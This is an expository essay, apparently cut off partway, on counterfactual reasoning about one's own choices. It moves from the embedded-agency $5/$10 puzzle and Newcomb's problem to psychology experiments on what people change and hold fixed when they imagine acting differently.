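# Imagining a Different Choice: Counterfactual Reasoning About Oneself and About the World

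## What is puzzling about asking "what if I chose differently?"

Counterfactual reasoning is thinking about how things would be if some fact were different. People reason this way about history and the weather, and about themselves whenever they make a decision, because deciding means comparing what several options would lead to when only one will happen. An *action counterfactual* is a claim about what would happen if an agent took an action, including one the agent won't take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes this kind of reasoning as crucial for learning, planning and deliberation.

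Most action counterfactuals seem easy. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of rational agents, gives a very easy example. Someone offers a person either $10 or $5. She cares only about the money, and she knows she will take the $10. What would happen if she took the $5 instead?

If she considers only *external consequences*, meaning what an action would bring about in the world outside the agent, she can answer at once that she would have $5. The question gets harder when she also considers what she is like. She can tell a five from a ten and prefers more money to less, and a person like that does not take the $5. So if she did take it, something would have to be wrong with her. Demski and Garrabrant give "I'd have to be blind!" as an example of the resulting thought. This is a *self-prediction*, a belief about what one will choose,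 or about what one must be like if one chose it. It is absurd as a forecast of what would follow from taking the $5, since picking up a bill does not affect anyone's eyesight.

Whether she imagines herself with $5 or blind with $5, that option looks worse than the $10, so she takes the $10 and her absurd belief does no harm. But this seems to be partly luck, because the belief happens to favor the option that pays more.

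Demski and Garrabrant worry about an agent that takes the $5, knows that it takes the $5, and keeps doing so because it makes absurd predictions about taking the $10. A human equivalent would be a man who knows he will take the five and thinks, "I'd only reach for the ten if it were counterfeit, so if I took the ten I'd end up with nothing." Given that belief, taking the five is sensible. His choice fits what he believed about himself, and because he never takes the ten, he never learns that it was real. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to imagine a real person stuck like this, but simple formal agents do get stuck, including a program that searches for proofs about its own behaviour and takes the $5 because of a proof it finds. They infer that human decision-making involves something that nobody yet understands. They offer no experiment to support this claim about people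 and rely on how easy the question feels.

### Agents inside the world they think about

It may seem odd to let the chooser have beliefs about her own choice. Much of the standard theory of rational choice leaves such beliefs out, and Demski and Garrabrant explain why with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. The game is a function from the buttons he presses to the pictures he sees. He can consider what any sequence of button presses would produce without thinking about himself, because he is not in the game. To choose well, he only needs to find the sequence with the highest score.

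Emmy is an *embedded agent*, an agent that is part of the world it models and so can reason about itself as one more object. She is trying to improve the environment she lives in, but she isn't given a function that takes her action as an input. Her action is a fact about the world. She will perform only one, and if she knows herself well enough, she can work out which. It is then unclear what she is comparing when she compares that action with the others.

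The difficulty is easy to miss from outside. Whoever writes down a decision problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, and can try different agents in its place. Emmy has to make that separation herself, from inside the world. One description of the woman with the two bills is that she does this without noticing, by treating herself as Alexei while she considers the question. That describes her success but doesn't explain how she knows where to divide herself from the rest of the world.

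Demski and Garrabrant use self-knowledge to show that we are confused about what "the consequences of an action" means, even when an agent only has to pick the larger sum of money. Their main concern is not that future machines will know too much about their own behaviour.

### Three questions in the same words

The question is confusing partly because it is ambiguous. Someone who asks "what if I chose differently?" may want to know what the other choice would cause, what it would show about her, or what must have been different for her to make it. The answers to these questions can conflict even if nobody has made a mistake.

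Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* uses an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Two people stand on a high roof with no safety net below. One says that if the other were to jump, he would die. The other replies that he has no death wish, so if he were to jump, there would be a net and he would live. Both remarks sound reasonable, yet they contradict each other. On Gallow's account, the first speaker holds fixed the absence of a net and reasons forward to what a jump would cause, while the second holds fixed his wish to live and reasons back to what would have had to happen before a jump. Jackson, however, thought the second speaker had confused two kinds of "if" sentence, and that his claim was false as a counterfactual.

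*Backtracking* is reasoning from a supposed event to the different past that would have led to it. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, gives the standard example. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him as usual. Lewis thinks a listener can rightly be persuaded of this, but that people soon return to assuming that the past would have been the same, including the quarrel, and that Jim would somehow have overcome his pride.

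Lewis also points out a verbal sign of the switch. When people backtrack, they tend to say "would have to be" or "would have to have been" where a plain "would" is otherwise enough. "I'd have to be blind!" has that form. The woman with the two bills began with the consequences of taking the $5 and, without any change of subject, is now describing what would have had to cause her to take it.

What an act would *show* is a separate question, although it often has the same answer. Suppose a friend who was out of the room hears that she may have taken the $5. He can reasonably think that if she took the five, she misread the bill. He is drawing a conclusion about the actual world from a piece of news. The encyclopedia entry on counterfactuals illustrates the contrast with two sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is plainly true, given that Kennedy was shot. "If Oswald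 hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a different claim and, as far as anyone knows, a false one. The friend's thought is like the first sentence. It is an example of *diagnostic reasoning*, which treats an action as a sign of facts that the action does not cause.

The friend does not know whether her eyes are good, and he uses her action to find out. When she backtracks, she already knows that her eyes are good, and she is working out which of the things she knows would have to be false if she took the $5. The two kinds of thought are easy to confuse because both arrive at bad eyesight, but neither describes an effect of taking the $5.

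She cannot answer the causal question while leaving the past entirely alone. Lewis considers a match that lies still, a foot from the striking surface, until the moment when we imagine it being struck. It cannot travel that distance instantly, so we also have to imagine a short transition in which it starts to move. The same presumably goes for a hand reaching for the $5, where the transition seems to include a moment of deciding. It is not obvious how much of the chooser should change along with the choice.

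If the laws of nature are deterministic, the actual beginning of the universe and the actual laws together guarantee that she takes the $10. So in any possible world where she takes the $5, either the beginning was different or a law was broken. Gallow observes that "no law would have been broken" and "the beginning would have been the same" both sound true, but that standard theories of counterfactuals must reject at least one of them. People don't notice this problem in everyday choices, because she would end up with $5 whichever claim is rejected.

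### The same act read as a sign and as an intervention

A numerical example illustrates the difference between what an act is evidence of and what it causes. In an invented population, half the people have a strong heart, which is worth 100 to each of them. People with strong hearts enjoy cold baths, and 80% of them take one, compared with 20% of everyone else. The bath does nothing for the heart, and its unpleasantness lowers its value by 1. Should someone who doesn't know whether her heart is strong take a cold bath?

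One approach uses *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given that another is so. To find the probability of B given A, divide the probability that both hold by the probability that A holds:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Among 100 people, 50 have strong hearts, and 40 of those bathe. Of the other 50 people, 10 bathe. That makes 50 bathers, 40 of them with strong hearts, so the probability of a strong heart given a bath is 40/50, or 0.8. Of the 50 who don't bathe, 10 have strong hearts, so the probability of a strong heart given no bath is 10/50, or 0.2.

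- Value of bathing, read as a sign: 0.8 × 100 − 1 = 79
- Value of not bathing, read as a sign: 0.2 × 100 = 20

These figures make a cold bath look like an excellent idea. They are also an accurate guide to what to expect when you learn that a stranger takes cold baths, so an insurer would be right to use them.

The other approach treats the bath as an *intervention*, meaning that someone sets the variable from outside, so its value is not evidence about its usual causes. If people took the bath because of a coin toss or a doctor's order, half of them would have strong hearts, the same proportion as among everybody else.

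- Value of bathing, read as an intervention: 0.5 × 100 − 1 = 49
- Value of not bathing, read as an intervention: 0.5 × 100 = 50

Now the bath is a small waste. Both calculations use the same population, but the act carries information about the heart only in the first.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the two readings separate notations. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, he writes P(y | X = x) for the probability of y after observing that X is x, and P(y | do(X = x)) for its probability when someone deliberately sets X to x. In a causal diagram, where an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, the "do" operation erases only the arrows leading into X. *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on decisions, gives an example with the same structure as the cold baths. A parasite causes serious illness and also makes its hosts fond of cats. If a person keeps the arrow from parasite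 to fondness when she reasons about her choice, she may avoid cats because adoring them would be a sign that she is infected. If she erases that arrow, adoring cats adds a small pleasure whether or not she is infected.

Treating one's own acts as evidence about the world can lead to foolish choices. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, mentions patients who would avoid the doctor to lower the probability that they are seriously ill, and people who would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974), published in *Scientific American*, gives a more personal case from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that causes both death in the mid-thirties and a tendency toward scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball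 because an academic career would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The father's identity was settled decades ago, so the man's choice of career changes only his estimate of who his father was.

Conditional probability also fails when someone is certain what she will choose. If the woman with the two bills is certain to take the $10, the probability that she takes the $5 is zero, and so is the probability that she takes the $5 and any particular outcome follows. The formula then gives 0/0, which is undefined. As Demski and Garrabrant note, an agent that uses this method cannot evaluate an option it knows it will not take. An intervention avoids the division because its calculation never uses the probability that she would take the $5 on her own.

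Pearl believes that causal modelling has settled the old dispute over which probability to use in deciding what to do. That seems fair for baths and barometers. But an intervention is defined as a change made from outside the system, and an embedded agent is part of the system, so her choice has causes within it. If she treats her choice as an intervention when deciding, she removes causal arrows that she knows are there, and it takes some argument to show that this is always right.

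### Newcomb's problem

*Newcomb's problem*, a choice whose payoff depends on an earlier, reliable prediction of that choice, has done more than any other case to keep the dispute going. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A being with an outstanding record of predictions presents a person with two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other is closed and holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. The being put the million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box. It left the box empty if it predicted that she would take both or let chance decide. She knows all of this, including that the being has already made its prediction and either filled the box or left it empty.

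| | Being predicted "closed box only" | Being predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Both readings of the cold bath apply here. Suppose the being is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. If the choice is treated as a sign of what is in the box, taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Many of the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* worked out that taking only the closed box has the higher expected value once accuracy passes 50.05%. If the choice is treated as an intervention, it cannot change what is already in the box. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking only the closed box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more for any q.

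Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good the world is likely to be given that one does it, so it treats the choice as a sign. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause, so it treats the choice as an intervention. People disagree about which to follow. In the first 148 letters that Gardner passed on to Nozick, 89 readers favoured taking only the closed box and 37 favoured taking both. Thirteen called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed some form of cheating, and four held that such a predictor could not exist. These were readers with enough of an opinion to write in. Academic philosophers seem less drawn to taking only the closed box. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 31% accepted or leaned towards it.

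The cold bath troubles hardly anyone once the arithmetic is laid out, and Newcomb's problem has the same arithmetic, so the difference must lie elsewhere. It may lie in the common cause. In the bath case, the common cause is the state of the person's heart, which has nothing to do with how she reasons about baths. In Newcomb's problem, as *Intervention* describes it, the common cause of choice and prediction is the person's character, which includes how she thinks about problems like this one. Her predictions about herself are also much better founded than before. "If I took the $5, I'd have to be blind" is a silly thing to expect, and she loses nothing by ignoring it, but "If I take both boxes, the closed one will turn out to be empty" is very probably true. People who take both boxes can accept this and still deny that it is a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

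In Demski and Garrabrant's description, an agent choosing between $5 and $10 has to cut one "you-shaped piece" out of the world, so that she can treat the rest as depending on what that piece does. But in Newcomb's problem the world contains more than one piece of roughly that shape, because whatever the predictor used to predict the agent must resemble her closely enough to get the answer right.

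## What do people change, and what do they hold fixed, when they imagine another choice?

People do something like cutting out Demski and Garrabrant's "you-shaped piece" whenever they imagine having acted differently. Psychologists have mostly studied this by asking people to complete a sentence about a story that begins "if only" and noting which part of the story they change. The woman with the two bills is already given one change, that she takes the $5, and only has to work out what else would be different. So it helps to ask both which facts people change when the choice is theirs and which they hold fixed when the change is given to them.

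### What people alter when they have a free hand

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky started the experimental work in 1982 with the simulation heuristic. They proposed that people work out what might have been by running events in their minds with something altered, and that some alterations come more easily than others. The entry on counterfactual thinking in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes three kinds of change. An uphill change adds something unlikely, a downhill change removes something unlikely, and a horizontal change swaps one event for another that was equally likely. People prefer downhill changes, probably because they are easier to imagine. For example, a driver who has an accident after taking an unusual route home tends to think "if only I had taken my usual route".

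By this measure, taking the $5 is an uphill change and going blind is a much larger one, which may be partly why the question sounds odd. Someone who is free to imagine any change has little reason to wonder what would happen if she did something pointless and out of character. But when she makes a decision, she has to compare her options, including the ones she would never take, and a preference for easy changes doesn't help her do that.

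Girotto, Legrenzi and Rizzo found in 1991 that people imagine alternatives to controllable events more often than to uncontrollable ones. Control can outweigh the tendency to change unusual events rather than usual ones, since readers will undo a character's stop at a bar even when he usually stops there. In *Counterfactual thinking about controllable events*, McCloy and Byrne (2000) found that people changed controllable acts more often when the acts seemed inappropriate. Frosch, Hancock and Egan (2015) separated control from causal role by writing stories in which a cause and an enabler (a condition that lets the cause take effect) together led to a bad outcome, and varying which was controllable. When only one was, people undid that one more often, whether it was the cause or the enabler.

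Much of this evidence comes from people reading about someone else. Readers may treat choices as the changeable part of a story and everything else as fixed, but that alone does not show that people naturally vary their own choices when they think about themselves.

### People who chose and people who read about it

*Postdecisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers* (Girotto, Ferrante and colleagues, 2007) compared people who had made a choice with people who had only read about one. *Shoulda, Woulda, Coulda…*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research, describes the set-up. The "actors" could win a reward by solving a maths problem, and chose between two sealed envelopes, one said to hold an easy problem and the other a difficult one. Both held a problem that was nearly impossible to solve in the time. After failing, the actors wrote down at least one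 way in which things would have been better for them. The "readers" read about a protagonist who faced the same choice and also failed, and wrote down how things would have been better for her.

Across eight studies, Girotto and colleagues found that readers tended to imagine that the protagonist had picked the other envelope, while actors kept their own choice and changed the problem, for instance by allowing themselves a calculator.

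Girotto and colleagues think that actors and readers answer differently because they have different information. An actor has just struggled with a sum, while a reader has a short story in which the choice of envelope is the main event. They reject the explanation that the actors were making excuses, because the difference also appeared where nobody could blame the actors for their decision. In a follow-up, *Counterfactual thoughts by experienced, observed and narrated events*, Girotto and co-authors (2011) added people who watched someone else choose the harder task and fail. These observers had no failure of their own to excuse, yet like the actors they imagined other ways of solving the problem. This counts against the excuse explanation, but it doesn't establish what watching and doing have in common that reading lacks. Girotto and co-authors suggest that both engage more attention.

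Pighin, Byrne and Tentori (2021), in *“If Only” Counterfactual Thoughts about Cooperative and Uncooperative Decisions in Social Dilemmas*, made the comparison in games where another person also makes a choice. Their first experiment used the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each wins three chocolates, and if both defect, each wins one. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets nothing and the defector gets five. Seventy-six students played against an opponent who, unknown to them, did not exist, and another 76 read about a student who played. The experimenters told the players who had cooperated that their opponent had defected, so they had won nothing, and asked them how things could have been better.

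A player in this position could have done better if either choice had been different. She would have won one chocolate if she had defected, and three if the other player had cooperated. Among the actual players, 71% imagined changing something outside their control, always the other player's choice, while 92% of readers imagined changing the protagonist's own choice. The players may have focused on the other player's choice because changing it would have won them three chocolates rather than one. To test this, Pighin and colleagues gave another 33 readers whatever the protagonist had won, and they still answered like the other readers. Readers also rated the protagonist's regret over her choice higher than players rated their own.

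Players and readers differed in a similar way in a second game, the Stag Hunt, where cooperating isn't a sacrifice because it gives the best result if the other player also cooperates. After a bad result, 73% of players changed something outside their control, and 68% of readers changed the protagonist's choice. Far fewer readers changed that choice when the result was good and they had to imagine something worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma story, only 20% of them changed the protagonist's choice alone.

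These results don't fit well with the idea that people naturally vary their own choice and leave the world as it was. Just after choosing, the players kept their own act fixed and imagined somebody else acting differently. The experiments measured which "if only" thought comes first after a particular kind of experience. They don't show that people are unable to vary their own act, or that they do it badly when asked, and Pighin and colleagues note that people who recall episodes from their own lives tend to change things they controlled. But the results do rule out one simple explanation of why the woman with the two bills answers quickly, which is that her own choice is always the first thing she thinks of changing.

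Brain scans have added only limited evidence on this question. *Neural activity associated with self, other, and object-based counterfactual thinking* (De Brigard, Spreng and colleagues, 2015) compared brain activity while people imagined changes involving themselves, other people or objects. Changes involving oneself or others engaged the default network more than changes involving objects did. This network includes regions that people use to recall episodes from their own lives, which suggests that imagining a different past for a person draws on memory.

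That finding does not easily explain why actors differ from readers, even though only actors have a fresh memory. *Neural differences between internal and external episodic counterfactual thoughts* (Khoudary, O'Neill and colleagues, 2022) separates thoughts in which one acts differently from thoughts in which the circumstances differ. According to the encyclopedia's entry, changes to the circumstances rely more on brain regions for general knowledge, yet actors favour those changes. Neither study shows what people hold fixed, because a woman who imagines herself with $5 and a woman who imagines herself blind with $5 are both imagining themselves.

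### Replaying events with a different choice

To find out what people hold fixed, an experimenter has to specify the change. *That was close!* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2022) does this with a simple computer game. A player on a grid has ten time steps to reach a star and can take a red path or a blue path. Most paths have a door, which opens or closes at random. The two paths always look alike at the start, so neither is the better choice, and the player cannot switch after choosing.

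Before each round, Wu and colleagues asked 50 people a *hypothetical* question, whether the player would win if she took a certain path. They asked another 50 people a *counterfactual* question after each round, whether she would have won if she had taken the other path. Everyone answered on a scale from 0 to 100 in each of the 18 rounds.

The two questions differ in how much the person answering knows about the doors. In one round, the player took the red path and lost because its door stayed closed, while the door on the blue path opened after the sixth step. Nobody could know this before the round, but afterwards people could see that she would probably have got through on the blue path, just in time. In another round, the same thing happened on the red path, but the blue door also stayed closed, so taking the blue path would have made no difference.

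Wu and colleagues built a computer model in which the player takes the shortest route along her path and occasionally stalls. For the hypothetical question, the model starts with the doors in their initial positions and lets them change at random. For the counterfactual question, it moves the player to the other path but makes the doors open and close when they actually did. It uses chance only for steps that nobody saw because the round had already ended. The model runs each question 1,000 times and counts the wins.

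In the best fit of the model's two adjustable parameters, each door had a 19% chance of changing at every step and the player had a 12% chance of stalling. A closed door therefore has a 0.81⁶, or about 28%, chance of staying closed through the first six steps. A hypothetical simulation has to cover many possible sequences of door changes, while a counterfactual simulation replays the sequence that happened and leaves only the player's stalling to chance.

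People's answers followed the same pattern. They were mostly near the middle of the scale before the round and usually confident one way or the other after it. The correlation between the model and people's average answers was 0.94 for counterfactual questions, where 1 would be perfect. It was 0.83 for hypothetical questions, but that figure depends heavily on one round with no doors, in which everybody could see that the player would win. People also expected less stalling than the model did. If the player needs all of the last four steps, a 12% risk of stalling at each gives her a 60% chance of winning (0.88⁴), but people rated her chances higher in such rounds.

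In a second experiment, another 50 people judged to what extent the player had won or lost *because* of the path she took. Wu and colleagues compared these answers with the hypothetical and counterfactual judgements from the first experiment. They also tried a rule of thumb that uses no simulation, only who won and which doors were open at the end.

| What predicts the "because" judgements | Correlation | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
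|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual judgements | 0.96 | 15.7 |
| Hypothetical judgements | 0.21 | 30.6 |
| Final picture only | 0.90 | 12.3 |

Counterfactual judgements are clearly better predictors than hypothetical ones. The rule of thumb has a lower correlation but the smallest typical error of the three, so its correlation alone understates how well it predicts. However, it has seven adjustable parameters, while the counterfactual judgements have none. It also cannot distinguish between rounds that end with the same doors open but in which a door opened at different times, as people did.

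When people imagine someone else making a different choice, they hold fixed the actual events that didn't depend on that choice, even ones that happened after it. Rose, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping things*, found that this ability takes some years to develop. In their task, Granny drops two identical objects, two friends catch them, and children decide which friend should get her only thank-you sticker. When children could see from the start where each object would land, they chose better than chance from an estimated age of 4.7 years. When they could see this only after the catch, and so had to replay the fall in their minds, the estimated age was 5.0.

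Unlike the question about the $5, though, Wu and colleagues' game doesn't require people to imagine someone acting out of character, because the two paths looked alike and a player could easily have taken either one. The experiment shows that people keep the doors as they were when they imagine the other choice, but it gives them no reason to imagine the player differently.

### Lewis's rule, and how "I'd have to be blind" breaks it

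Lewis's 1979 account of counterfactuals deals with acts that are out of character too. It compares possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might have been. "If she took the $5, she would have $5" is true if she ends up with $5 in the worlds most like ours in which she takes it. Everything then depends on what counts as alike. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, quotes Lewis's priorities for ordinary, non-backtracking cases, which come to this, in order of importance:

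1. Avoid large and widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches our world exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to facts that are merely roughly similar.

In practice, applying the list means keeping the past, inserting a small departure just before the act, and letting events run on from there by the usual laws. Suppose the laws are deterministic. In one possible world, the woman's past is unchanged until just before she reaches out, when a few nerve cells fire contrary to law and her hand goes to the five. In another, no law is broken, but the past differs throughout, so no stretch of it exactly matches the actual past. Lewis gives more weight to exact match than to avoiding a small violation, so the closer world is the one with the late departure, where her eyes are fine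 and she has $5.

A world in which she is blind is less similar to the actual one. If she lost her sight years ago, that world either needs a small violation of its own or has a different past throughout, and it loses years of exact match with no gain in similarity elsewhere. If she loses her sight a second before choosing, the departure has to disable her eyes, and even then she might pick up the ten by luck. Someone who says "I'd have to be blind" assumes that taking the $5 needs a sensible explanation. Under Lewis's rule, it needs only the smallest late departure that gets her hand to the bill, even if that departure makes no sense.

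People share some of Lewis's preference for late changes. According to the encyclopedia's entry on counterfactual thinking, when changing any of several events would have altered the result, people prefer to change one that came later in the sequence. But this only describes which event people undo when they are free to choose, and it hardly shows that they rank possible worlds by Lewis's list. Stern reports several objections from the philosopher James Woodward, including that the list is too vague to settle every case and that it is unclear why anyone would judge similarity this way. Woodward thinks it more natural to say that people hold fixed whatever the act does not cause. Lewis could not say that without circularity, because he wanted to define causation in terms of counterfactuals.

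### Two ways to compute the answer

Causal models make it possible to state both readings exactly. Stern uses an example of Pearl's about a firing squad. If the court orders an execution, the captain signals, and if the captain signals, the riflemen X and Y both fire. One shot is enough to kill the prisoner. Write U for the court's order, C for the signal, X and Y for the shots and D for the death, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

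C = U, X = C, Y = C, D = max(X, Y)

A court ordered an execution, X fired, and the prisoner died. There are two ways to imagine that X had not fired. An intervention replaces the equation for X with X = 0 and leaves the other equations and the court's order unchanged. Backtracking keeps every equation and changes the starting fact U, the court's order, so that the equations give X = 0.

| | Order | Signal | X fires | Y fires | Prisoner dies |
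|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| X does not fire, by intervention | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| X does not fire, by backtracking | no | no | no | no | no |

The prisoner's fate depends on the reading because the captain's signal also affects him through Y. If X were the only rifleman, the prisoner would survive on both readings, and only our belief about the captain would differ.

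The same test distinguishes the woman with the two bills from the man who thinks he would reach for the ten only if it were counterfeit. Her eyesight affects how much money she gets only by affecting which bill she picks up, so backtracking to blindness doesn't change the value of the $5 bill, however much it distorts the rest of the imagined situation. A counterfeit bill would affect his money directly, so when he backtracks to one, he changes the payoff of the option he is supposed to be evaluating, whereas an intervention would leave the bill genuine.

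Backtracking also needs more information. Suppose that the woman takes the $10 if she can see properly and cares about money, and otherwise takes the $5. To get her to take the $5 by backtracking, we can change her eyesight, her interest in money, or both, and the equations don't determine which. We also have to judge how easily each fact could have been different. If she thinks her eyesight could have failed ten times more easily than her interest in money, then bad eyesight should get ten times the weight of not caring about money. With an intervention, she doesn't need these weights, because she can work out what would follow from taking the $5 without knowing why she wouldn't take it.

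This convenience has an odd side effect, even when someone imagines doing what she really does. In the firing squad example, X did fire. If we intervene to make him fire, the outcome is the same, but his firing no longer depends on the captain's signal. If we then suppose that the captain had not signalled, X still shoots and the prisoner dies. Without the intervention, supposing no signal means that nobody shoots and the prisoner lives. Stern discusses a result of this kind by Rachel Briggs (2012), that a basic rule of inference (from "A" and "if A, then B", infer "B") can fail when "if" sentences contain other "if" sentences. So an agent who will actually take the $10, and who treats her own acts as interventions, has to assume for the purpose of the calculation that she would still take it if her eyesight were bad.

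### When people reason backwards

People generally seem to avoid backtracking when a question describes something like an intervention. The entry on causal reasoning in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a barn that survives a small fire after the sprinklers come on. Would it have burned down if the sprinklers had not worked? Someone who backtracked could argue that the sprinklers always respond to fire, so if they had stayed off, there would have been no fire and the barn would be safe. The entry cites Sloman and Lagnado (2005) as evidence that people instead keep the fire and imagine the sprinklers failing, as the causal model requires.

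The wording may matter here. Sprinklers that "did not work" were broken, which already explains why they stayed off, so people don't need to suppose that there was no fire. In Lewis's story of the quarrel, by contrast, nothing explains why Jim would ask for help. Perhaps people backtrack when an imagined event seems to need an explanation and none is given. That would fit "I'd have to be blind!", since taking the smaller bill looks senseless, and it would also fit how easily people imagined the other path in Wu and colleagues' game. This is a guess, but experiments could test it by describing the same odd choice with and without a reason and seeing whether that changes what people believe about the past. Experiments on choices that people are about to make would be closer to the woman's own situation.

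### Is this useful for choosing better next time?

Stern suggests why someone might want to hold the circumstances fixed. Pete Carroll coached the Seattle Seahawks in Super Bowl XLIX. He called a pass on their last offensive play, the other team intercepted it, and Seattle narrowly lost. Carroll can wonder what would have happened if he had called a run, or what would have had to happen earlier in the game for him to call one. Knowing about the earlier events won't help him the next time he faces the same situation. He needs to know what a run would have led to from that position, against that defence. If he changes only the call and its effects, he can apply the answer to any similar moment in a later game.

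Stern offers this as an argument about what would be useful, not as a finding about people. As psychology, it accounts fairly well for what people hold fixed. A person who wants to learn what a different choice, or a working sprinkler, is worth should hold the doors and the fire fixed.

The idea that counterfactual thinking serves to improve later choices does less well at explaining what people alter. If that were its purpose, people who have just made a choice and may have to make another should be the most likely to imagine choosing differently, because they have much more to gain than people who only read about the choice. Instead, readers change the choice, while actors imagine having a calculator or a kinder opponent. Petrocelli and co-authors (2012) conclude that the actors' tendency would seem to make useful changes in behaviour less likely.

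People may not take "how could things have been better?" as a request for advice. In *The game would have been better for me if…*, Stragà and colleagues found that children aged 8 to 13 who had played a game focused more on things they could control when imagining how a future game could go better than when imagining how the last one could have. Earlier research had found the same pattern in adults. Adults who have just failed at a puzzle also think mostly of things under their control if an experimenter asks for an "if only" thought that would be useful next time, but few do so without that prompt. So people can imagine acting differently when the answer would be useful, but they don't seem to do it by default when looking back. This suggests that "if only" thoughts also serve other purposes, such as explaining what happened.

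Even for someone who wants to improve, holding her character fixed is not always best. A man who loses his temper in every negotiation probably already knows that he would have got a better price by staying calm, so he gains little from being told. He would do better to ask the backtracking question of what would have had to be different for him to stay calm, such as more sleep or a less irritating opponent.

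Stern's argument also assumes that the next situation will not depend on how Carroll has learned to choose, which is false in Newcomb's problem. A person who has just won the million can hold the boxes' contents fixed and conclude that taking both would have paid more. But if she takes both next time, the being will probably have foreseen it, and she will get only $1,000. Carroll faces a milder version of this difficulty. The tape may show that a run would have scored against a defence that expected a pass, but next season's opposing coaches have also seen the tape and may expect a run.

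## Do people treat their own choice as a cause or as a sign?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people looking back at a choice, their own or someone else's. Someone who has yet to choose is in a different position, because her choice may be good or bad news about herself and she can still decide which. She treats the choice as a cause if she considers only its effects, and as a sign if she makes it in order to get the good news. Psychologists have found that people do both.

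### Choosing as intervening

The main case that people treat their own choice as a cause comes from the psychologists Sloman and Hagmayer. In *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (2006), they suggest that a person who deliberates builds a simplified causal model of her situation and imagines intervening on it, so she doesn't read an option as a sign of its usual causes. For example, people carrying umbrellas are a good sign of rain, but nobody deciding whether to take an umbrella thinks that leaving it at home would keep the day dry.

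Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, separate the claim that people decide by using causal models from the claim that they regard their own choice as an intervention. Someone could use a causal model without regarding her choice as an intervention. For example, she might know that cold baths do nothing for the heart and that people with strong hearts enjoy them, and still take a bath to feel reassured about her heart.

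To test the first claim, an experimenter needs stories with the same statistics but different causes. Suppose that dog owners live longer than other people (the example is invented). In one story, walking the dog strengthens the owner's heart. In another, healthy people are more likely to get a dog in the first place. Someone who goes by the statistics alone should recommend a dog in both cases, while someone who uses a causal model should recommend it only in the first. In the first two of Hagmayer and Sloman's four experiments, participants chose according to the causal structure rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures* (Nichols and Danks, 2007) describes a similar result from an earlier study by Hagmayer and Sloman. People wanted to bring about one event to obtain another if they had read that the first caused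 the second, but were comparatively indifferent if they had read that a hidden common cause produced both.

This is good evidence that people don't simply follow correlations, but weaker evidence for the second claim. A participant who reads that dog owners were healthy to begin with may turn down the dog because it wouldn't make her healthier, without having any view about what getting one would reveal. Hagmayer and Sloman's other two experiments address that claim more directly, because they compared choices with interventions and found that participants treated the two similarly.

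Saito and Shimazaki (2010), in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, tested the same idea with a common cause. They asked participants to estimate probabilities after an observation, an intervention and a deliberate choice. In the dog example, these would be learning that a woman has a dog, that someone assigned her one, and that she decided to get one. They found that estimates after a choice were close to those after an intervention, as we would expect if people think of choosing as intervening.

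Saito and Shimazaki also found a mistake in participants' reasoning. They had varied the base rate, meaning how common something is in the population before anyone intervenes, but participants' estimates after a choice did not reflect the difference. A correct causal reasoner would have used the base rate, because people whom a doctor orders into a cold bath have strong hearts as often as everyone else does. The intervention adds no information about the heart, so the base rate still applies. In a second experiment, Saito and Shimazaki varied the strength of the causal links and concluded that participants were neglecting the common cause. Perhaps people who mentally cut the link between a cause and their choice then forget about the cause altogether.

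People neglect base rates in many other tasks, so choosing may not be the cause. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a review of research in both fields, mention a well-known puzzle in which people work out the probability of cancer after a positive mammogram. Krynski and Tenenbaum found in 2007 that people were less likely to neglect the base rate when they were told that benign cysts caused the false positives. This suggests that people use numbers better when they can see how each one fits into a causal explanation.

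### Choices based on experience

Outside the laboratory, people rarely get a written account of what causes what. Nichols and Danks therefore had 48 students at Carnegie Mellon University learn from examples. The students played plant biologists who wanted a flower to bloom. They looked through a series of cases on a computer, each showing which of two fertilizers someone had applied and whether the plant bloomed. Then they chose one fertilizer to apply themselves and received $1 if it worked.

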